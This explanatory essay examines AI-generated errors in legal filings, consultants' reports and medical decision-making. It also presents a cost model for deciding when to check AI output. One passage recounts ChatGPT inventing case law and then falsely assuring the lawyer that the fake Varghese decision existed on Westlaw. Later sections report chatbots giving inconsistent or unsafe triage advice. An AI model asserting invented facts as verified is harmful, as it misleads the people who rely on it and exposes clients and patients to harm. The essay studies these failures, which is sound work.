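Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. His firm mostly worked in state courts, and its research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used.

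Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) recounts that Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to argue his side, then asked for supporting case law and later for more cases. ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that don't exist. Schwartz testified that he had "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine". That belief gave him an innocent explanation when he couldn't find one of the decisions, *Varghese*. He told the court he had thought ChatGPT must be finding the cases somewhere, and that they might be unpublished or hard to access.

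Anyone who read *Varghese* closely would have had doubts. It begins as a claim over one man's wrongful death, becomes another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. But Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court, checked only its style and grammar. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed the research was sound.

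Avianca's lawyers told the court on March 15, 2023 that they couldn't find most of the cases. When the judge ordered copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the answer that it existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main US legal databases.

Schwartz did not verify the case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and it isn't clear when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that he asked before submitting the cases or the excerpts, and that ChatGPT misled him. His later declaration said that he asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the case was fake.

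Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as an author. Castel found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith because of what he did after the objection, including hiding his failure to find *Varghese*. The judge wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April. The misconception explains why Schwartz filed invented cases, but only partly why he defended them for the next two months.

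### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* counted 129 cases in the database's first weeks. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The latest count, from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), is 2,334 as of November 23, 2026.

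The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. However, recent figures tend to rise as he finds more decisions. Subtracting this year's 1,390 cases from the database's total leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. He must have added about 230 of them later, and similar additions could erase much of this year's fall.

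Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 US entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, so the database is not a list of sanctioned lawyers.

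The database also can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers only decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing, and mostly those where the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and most errors outside court. If US lawyers had used AI in 100,000 filings this year, the 361 entries would be about 0.4% of them, but if courts had caught only one bad filing in ten, the true share would be about 3.6%.

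*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Some entries in such lists may not involve AI. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court didn't determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another company's tracker listed the case as an AI incident.

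Counts for Britain also depend on what they include. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year, a count that also covered undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools.

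### Different failures in 2026

In *Mata*, the opposing lawyers exposed the fake cases. That safeguard failed in a Mississippi contract dispute where both sides cited non-existent cases. *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'* (Amir, 2026) reports that the judge removed the lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI. An opponent who also relies on a chatbot is less likely to look up the cited decisions.

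A lawyer can now get an invented case without opening a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) reports that a senior prosecutor in England cited one to the High Court, and that the Guardian understood it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Schwartz was wrong to think ChatGPT was a search engine, but search engines now display generated answers too, which makes the two easier to confuse.

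Other failures involve no invented cases. Bot Mutiny describes an English police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The statement needed to come from the witness, even if every sentence Copilot wrote had been accurate.

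In Delaware, a plaintiffs' lawyer misdescribed real cases in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*). He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that he used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm was testing, to help draft and condense arguments. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, but he filed the brief without checking them himself.

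The opposing side objected that the brief contained made-up quotations and legal rules. The next day, the lawyer admitted using AI and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The cases were real, so looking up their names would not have revealed the errors without reading the decisions. In November, the judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

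His clients won the fee dispute anyway. The firm avoided a sanction because its review policy and training persuaded the judge that it had acted responsibly. The policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed the training, but these measures hadn't kept the errors out of the brief.

### Do legal research tools solve the problem?

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search real cases before answering. As with web search, this reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them.

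In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested three AI legal research tools and GPT-4 in 2024 on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. By that measure, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, on 43%.

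Retrieval helped, but many errors remained. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. That case is real, but the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A lawyer who checked only whether *Casey* existed would have missed the problem. The tools also sometimes confused what a party had argued with what the court had decided.

Some of the questions contained false premises or were difficult by design, so these rates don't apply to routine research. The products have also changed since 2024. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that three newer legal tools and ChatGPT all outscored a group of unaided lawyers on 200 research questions. That test didn't include the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products, so it doesn't measure how much they have improved.

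Court decisions from 2026 show that specialist tools still produce errors, but not how often. In *Farris*, a federal appeal in April, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which tools are safer, because nobody knows how many filings were written with each one.

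The errors also appear to be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as saying in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. If models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, courts may notice a smaller share of the errors, which could help explain the recent fall in recorded incidents.

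Fake cases can also appear in legal databases, because judges name them in the decisions that condemn them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new Lexis notice on decisions that contain "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". A researcher who ignores the notice could search for an invented case, find it named in a decision, and conclude that it is real.

### What lawyers must do

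US lawyers had a duty to check their filings before ChatGPT existed. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Judge Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. He also wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper.

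In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association applied lawyers' general ethical duties to generative AI. Vaquill quotes its advice that managers must set clear policies on AI use and that the amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion doesn't bind the states, which set their own rules for lawyers.

The High Court in England was more specific in *Ayinde* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases. In the other, 18 of 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure this.

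Courts disagree about whether AI needs rules of its own. Florida now requires anyone who signs a court filing to confirm that every cited authority exists and is accurately cited, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their AI use but decided against it. A general rule like Florida's spares a judge from having to establish where a false citation came from. In the Nebraska case, the court referred the lawyer for possible discipline without deciding whether AI was involved.

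The lawyer's response to the discovery of an error also affects the sanction:

| Case | What the lawyer did afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | Was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing AI use and apologizing | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
| Eleventh Circuit employment appeal, July 2026 | Would not say where the citations came from | Opponent's fees for the sanctions dispute and a disciplinary referral |
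| Delaware federal case, August 2026 | Acknowledged filing AI drafting without proper review | Warning but no sanction |

Vaquill describes the first two cases, and Human Resources Director describes the third. In the fourth, Choe-Groves (2026) contrasted the lawyer's openness with another lawyer's silence about a fake case he knew he couldn't find. The cases differ in other ways, including the number of false citations, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of honesty. But the judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* both wrote that more openness could have reduced the sanction.

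The financial cost is usually modest. Vaquill calculated a median of $3,000 across the 158 US entries that involved lawyers and recorded a sum. The largest sum was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers in that case deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the legal claims those cases had supported, which the judge called a coverup.

### Consultants' reports

No opposing lawyer checks a consultant's report. In 2025 the Australian government published a report that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. The report was about the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

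Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and it repaid the final instalment of its fee. The firm didn't say that AI had caused the errors. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed, but Rudge objected that readers couldn't trust recommendations built on such a flawed method. The recommendations could still be right, since the consultants had other evidence, but the false references made that harder for readers to judge.

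Like Deloitte's report, a publication on AI by KPMG, another large consulting firm, contained many AI hallucinations, according to Hale (2026) in *A major KPMG report on AI*. Two reports can't show how common such errors are in consulting, where most work is private and there is no equivalent of Charlotin's database.

### Why didn't they check?

Ignorance explains some of these errors, and Schwartz's testimony is the clearest example. But Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses. If ignorance were the main cause, publicity and training should have helped. The rising number of lawyers in the database doesn't show whether they did, because AI use was rising too, and the share of AI users who file false citations may have fallen.

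Individual cases are stronger evidence that knowing the risk isn't enough. The Delaware lawyer led his firm's internal AI training. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer, after learning that he had cited an invented case, promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited more non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. By then he must have known that the tool could invent cases.

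Time pressure may be part of the reason. If AI saves a lawyer four hours on a brief with 30 citations, and each takes eight minutes to check, checking takes all four hours. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the same point about office work in general. In another Delaware federal case, a local lawyer told the court that he had received the filing at the last minute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found he too had broken professional rules, but fined only his two colleagues. Lawyers facing a sanction have a reason to blame deadlines, so their accounts are weak evidence of how often deadlines are the cause.

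Weak supervision is easier to establish because it appears in the court records. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT. The Delaware subcommittee chair relied on a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and at first blamed an oversight by the paralegal. In each case, the person who signed treated a colleague's involvement as a check without finding out what the colleague had read. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that they didn't validate AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Lawyers do have opponents and judges who can catch their mistakes, but usually only after they have filed.

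The largest group in the database is people who represent themselves, and none of this explains their mistakes. They have no firm to supervise them, and Hicks notes that they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. A professional can be told to read the cited cases, but someone without legal training may read a real case and not recognize that the chatbot has misstated it.

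## What happens to medical decisions when the model is wrong, or right and ignored?

Court records show some of the errors that lawyers missed, but not how often lawyers caught errors. Medical researchers can measure both by planting errors in a model's advice and counting how many doctors follow it. They have also run trials in working clinics, where good advice that nobody follows can be the bigger problem.

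### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written descriptions, called vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference sources.

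For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician calls these errors clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
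| Diagnostic accuracy (reasoning score) | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in diagnostic accuracy was 14.0 points. If that average covers all six cases, and the errors planted in three of them did not lower accuracy on the other three, accuracy on the affected cases fell by about 28 points. The drop was probably larger among the physicians who consulted ChatGPT.

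Physicians were randomly assigned to receive the flawed advice, so this is good evidence that bad advice causes bad diagnoses. It doesn't show that ChatGPT makes physicians worse overall, because no group worked without AI and half of the advice in one group was deliberately wrong.

The net effect depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose physicians score 75% alone (an invented figure), 85% with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, they average 82%. They would score higher without it only if it were wrong in more than about 36% of cases.

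The trial also can't show that the training was useless, since everyone had it and untrained physicians might have followed more of the errors. Other researchers have tested remedies, including a nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* and different formats of explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

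### Does experience protect doctors?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A simulated AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram, and Sánchez notes that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of correct ratings by radiologists' experience. The last column combines the results for the AI's 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

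| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These figures don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the same images without the suggestions, so some of the errors may have had other causes.

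The radiologists also misrated about a fifth of the images for which the suggestion was right. The simulated system was right on 70% of the images, so anyone who accepted every suggestion would have beaten the two less experienced groups and roughly matched the most experienced one.

Real screening has gone better than this experiment might suggest. Radiologists can be prone to automation bias and still do better with a good AI system than without it. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants that tested an AI system for reading mammograms (an image-analysis program, not a language model). Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

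### Good advice that physicians did not use

The best-known evidence of the opposite failure comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, while the others had only the conventional resources.

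The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 directly, its median score was 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The physicians may have received worse answers than the researchers did, because they wrote their own prompts while the researchers had refined theirs. Nine of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 had used such a model once or never. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, also points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

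The scoring may have favored the model too. Physicians earned points for the final diagnosis and next steps, but also for writing down the evidence for and against each of three diagnoses. A model can list every relevant finding in seconds, whereas a physician with ten minutes per case may leave out what seems obvious. The model's result is also imprecise because it comes from three runs on six cases. The interval for its 16-point lead is 2 to 30 points.

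Later trials found larger benefits. The same review describes one in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five vignettes. They scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused Goh and colleagues' vignettes and scoring with 70 physicians. They kept GPT-4 but instructed it to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own answer first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different.

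This suggests that much of the gap in the earlier trial came from how physicians used the model. However, the 75% comes from the answers one group gave before consulting the AI, so part of that group's gain may come from a second look. The AI's input also did some harm, since that group's scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

The physicians also influenced the model. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first and 3% of the time when the model did. A physician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for it before telling the model what she thinks.

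People with less expertise may gain more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students diagnosed only three cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it, and also outperformed the model alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for this outcome, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone.

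### A simulated consultation

A vignette gives the doctor all the relevant facts, but with a real patient the doctor has to ask for them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a patient played by a language model. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation.

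The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. Their first diagnosis was correct 57% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also favors the assistant, because the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up. The authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

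The researchers also ran the assistant in the background when the doctors couldn't see it, to estimate how often a doctor would have made the same mistake as the AI anyway. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's suggestion. The figures for right suggestions are calculated from the study's totals.

| AI's suggestion | Hidden from the doctor | Shown to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
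| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Doctors who never saw the wrong suggestions still matched 40% of them, so seeing the suggestions probably accounts for fewer than ten of the 29 matches among doctors who did. Without this comparison, all 29 might have looked like overreliance. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study can't rule out that showing wrong suggestions had no effect.

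If the estimates are roughly right, showing doctors a suggestion raised their agreement with it about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, so they didn't show much ability to pick out the bad advice. They still did better overall because the AI was right in 62% of the consultations.

The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases (a gain of 44 points) and to do slight harm on the easiest (a loss of 8 points). The true difference is probably smaller, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how the unassisted doctors performed. A case on which those doctors did badly by chance therefore counted as hard and made the assistant look better.

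### What happened in working clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested GPT-4o with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, treated the patients. The model reviewed the officers' notes as they typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The study randomly assigned the 103 officers to work with or without the tool, and the main analysis covered 9,347 visits.

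The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so any benefit was probably modest.

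Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and rated the notes, including diagnoses and treatment plans, higher when officers had the tool. These ratings are weaker evidence of better decisions, because the software let officers copy parts of the model's suggestions into their notes.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, which signal a critical concern. They judged the model's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts said the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

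Even if the 716 unjustified decisions included all 195 cases of full compliance and all 82 cases without clearly safe advice, 439 would remain. So in at least 44% of the red alerts, an officer failed to follow safe advice fully and had no good reason. This is strong evidence of underreliance in ordinary care.

Few of the red alerts contained bad advice, so false alarms, which often lead people to ignore a warning system, seem unlikely to explain why officers ignored these alerts. Officers may have seen too many trivial yellow alerts, or the advice in the red ones may have been hard to carry out. The ratings aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

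*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in China that looked for signs of the opposite problem. Patients at two hospitals talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist. The chatbot wrote a report with the patient's history and possible diagnoses, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

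Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own than for patients who didn't use it (3.14 minutes versus 4.41). The patients who used it also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. The researchers checked whether doctors were copying the AI's reasoning by testing whether a program could identify, from the doctors' notes, which patients had used the chatbot. The program did little better than chance.

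This suggests that doctors didn't copy the AI's reports wholesale, but they could still have anchored on its diagnosis. They read the report on the patient's phone, which Tao and colleagues arranged to prevent direct copying. Many notes were also missing. Where doctors had recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's more than 90% of the time. Both may have been right, or doctors may have accepted the AI's suggestion and described it in their own words. The trial's main outcomes were the length and quality of consultations, so a shorter visit doesn't show that the patient got the right treatment.

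### When patients ask a chatbot themselves

Many people consult a chatbot before involving a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well language models help people make medical decisions, using 1,298 participants in the UK. Each person read a scenario, such as a sudden severe headache, decided what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health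 websites.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than people without a model. Users chose the right kind of care less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as people without a model.

In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, compared with 95% when given the full scenario. The transcripts show that users often left out information the models needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of this information, and only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later.

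The larger loss came afterwards, when about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition didn't include one in their final answer. Part of the reason is that people without medical training had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant.

The models could also be inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from their own conversation that the advice might have been different.

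Tests without real people would have missed much of this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, 60.7% of the answers included a relevant condition, and the simulated results for each scenario didn't predict how well real people did on it. A developer who tests a health chatbot only on exam questions or simulated patients may therefore greatly overestimate how much it will help.

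The participants used models from 2024, but newer products can give poor advice even when they receive all the facts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health product on 60 vignettes, with no human users. According to *CARE-Bench*, the product recommended too little care for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Better communication alone wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who follows advice that recommends too little care may stay home with an emergency.

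Chatbots may do better at helping people prepare for an appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), by researchers at Google, compared a chatbot designed for this purpose with a minimally prompted one that used the same model. In the study, 802 US adults had 866 conversations about their own health. The specialized chatbot's responses fit the patient's health context in 98.9% of cases, a rate 8.5% higher than the basic version's. The study did not establish whether either chatbot improved the appointment or the patient's health.

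### Why the results differ

The trials seem to disagree about whether AI helps, but they tested it under very different conditions:

| Study | AI | How often it was wrong | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Planted errors in half of one group's cases | Written cases | Diagnostic reasoning |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated | 30% of suggestions | Mammograms in an experiment | Correct rating |
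| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Median score of 92% alone | Written cases | Diagnostic reasoning |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | Average score of 87% alone | Written cases | Diagnostic reasoning |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Assistant built on GPT-4o | 38% of consultations | Simulated conversations, difficult cases | Correct diagnosis among three |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate | Kenyan clinics | Treatment failure |
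| Tao and colleagues | Small OpenAI model | Not measured against a correct diagnosis | Chinese hospitals | Consultation length and ratings |
| Bean and colleagues | Three models from 2024 | 5% for conditions, 44% for type of care | Imagined illness | Conditions and type of care |

The error rates aren't directly comparable, because the 38% comes from deliberately difficult cases and the 4% counts only advice that experts considered unsafe or inappropriate. But the difference between them helps explain why harm from bad advice is easy to see in the experiments, where wrong advice was common, and hard to find in the Kenyan clinics.

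A wrong answer to a vignette always lowers the score, but a patient with a mild infection may recover even after a wrong diagnosis. About 98% of the Kenyan patients had no treatment failure whether or not their officer had the tool, which left little room to show a benefit. A change in a doctor's thinking can therefore alter a reasoning score without having a measurable effect on patients within two weeks.

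None of these trials used the leading models of late 2026. As models improve, ignoring them leads to more errors relative to following them. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75 of 100 cases and a model is right in 95. A doctor who ignored the model would avoid being misled in at most five cases but would miss the chance to correct at least 20 errors, although a mistake in one of those five cases might be fatal.

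## Which answers should be checked, and how?

Checking every sentence a model writes can take longer than doing the work by hand, but someone who checks nothing will eventually let a serious error through. Which answers to check, and how, depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely the check is to find the error, how much harm the error would do, and how much work the check takes.

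### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the average loss is *p* × *L*. A check removes a share *d* of that loss but costs *c* every time, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose checking a citation in a brief costs $150 and finds 90% of errors, and an error would cost $50,000. If 2% of citations are wrong, each check saves $900 on average (0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000), well above its cost. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.2%, each check saves only $90, less than the check costs. The break-even error rate is the cost of a check divided by the average amount it saves when a citation is wrong. Here that is $150 / (0.9 × $50,000), or about 0.33%, which is one citation in 300.

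The table adds two more invented cases:

| Output | *p* | *d* | *L* | Average saving | *c* | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, older model | 2% | 0.9 | $50,000 | $900 | $150 | Yes |
| Citation, better model | 0.2% | 0.9 | $50,000 | $90 | $150 | No |
| Drug dose | 0.2% | 0.9 | $1,000,000 | $1,800 | $10 | Yes |
| Wording of an internal email | 10% | 0.9 | $20 | $1.80 | $5 | No |

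The email is 50 times as likely as the dose to contain an error, but only the dose is worth checking.

The rule leaves out false alarms, which add to the cost of checking. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct citations and each wrong rejection wastes $200 of work, checking costs about $10 more per citation on average.

### Why the numbers are hard to get

Nobody knows *p* exactly for the task. Benchmark scores come from other questions, and a model's stated confidence is only a rough guide. A firm can estimate *p* by checking a random sample of its own outputs, but a small sample is weak evidence about rare errors. If 100 outputs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, about nine times the break-even rate of 0.33% for the citations. The firm would need roughly 900 outputs without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below break-even.

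*L* depends on whose loss the checker counts. The median sanction in Vaquill's data on US lawyers was $3,000, but a client whose case fails may lose far more. A lawyer who counted only the sanction would value checking an older model's citation at $54 and skip the check.

Averages are a poor guide to irreversible losses. A hospital can't offset a patient's death against the time it saved on routine letters. It can instead set a maximum acceptable risk and add checks until the share of answers that are still wrong after checking, *p* × (1 − *d*), falls below it. If 0.2% of answers are wrong (*p*) and checks catch 90% of those errors (*d*), one answer in 5,000 is still wrong.

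Someone should approve an irreversible action, such as a payment, a deletion or an injection, before it happens. A later check may be enough for a draft that colleagues can still correct.

Finally, *d* can fall as models improve. A reviewer finds an error about once in 50 answers when the error rate is 2%, but only about once in 500 when it is 0.2%, and a reviewer with other work to do may then stop looking closely. If *d* fell from 0.9 to 0.5, checking the better model's citations would save $50 instead of $90. Under the rule, the case for checking would be even weaker, although a larger share of the errors would get through.

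An organization can measure *d* by planting known errors, as researchers did in the medical trials. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, *d* is about 0.7, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

### Two checks can miss the same error

A second check can raise *d*, but how much depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If each check misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If both miss the same errors, 20% still get through.

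Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

For two checks that each miss 20%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both |
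|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% |
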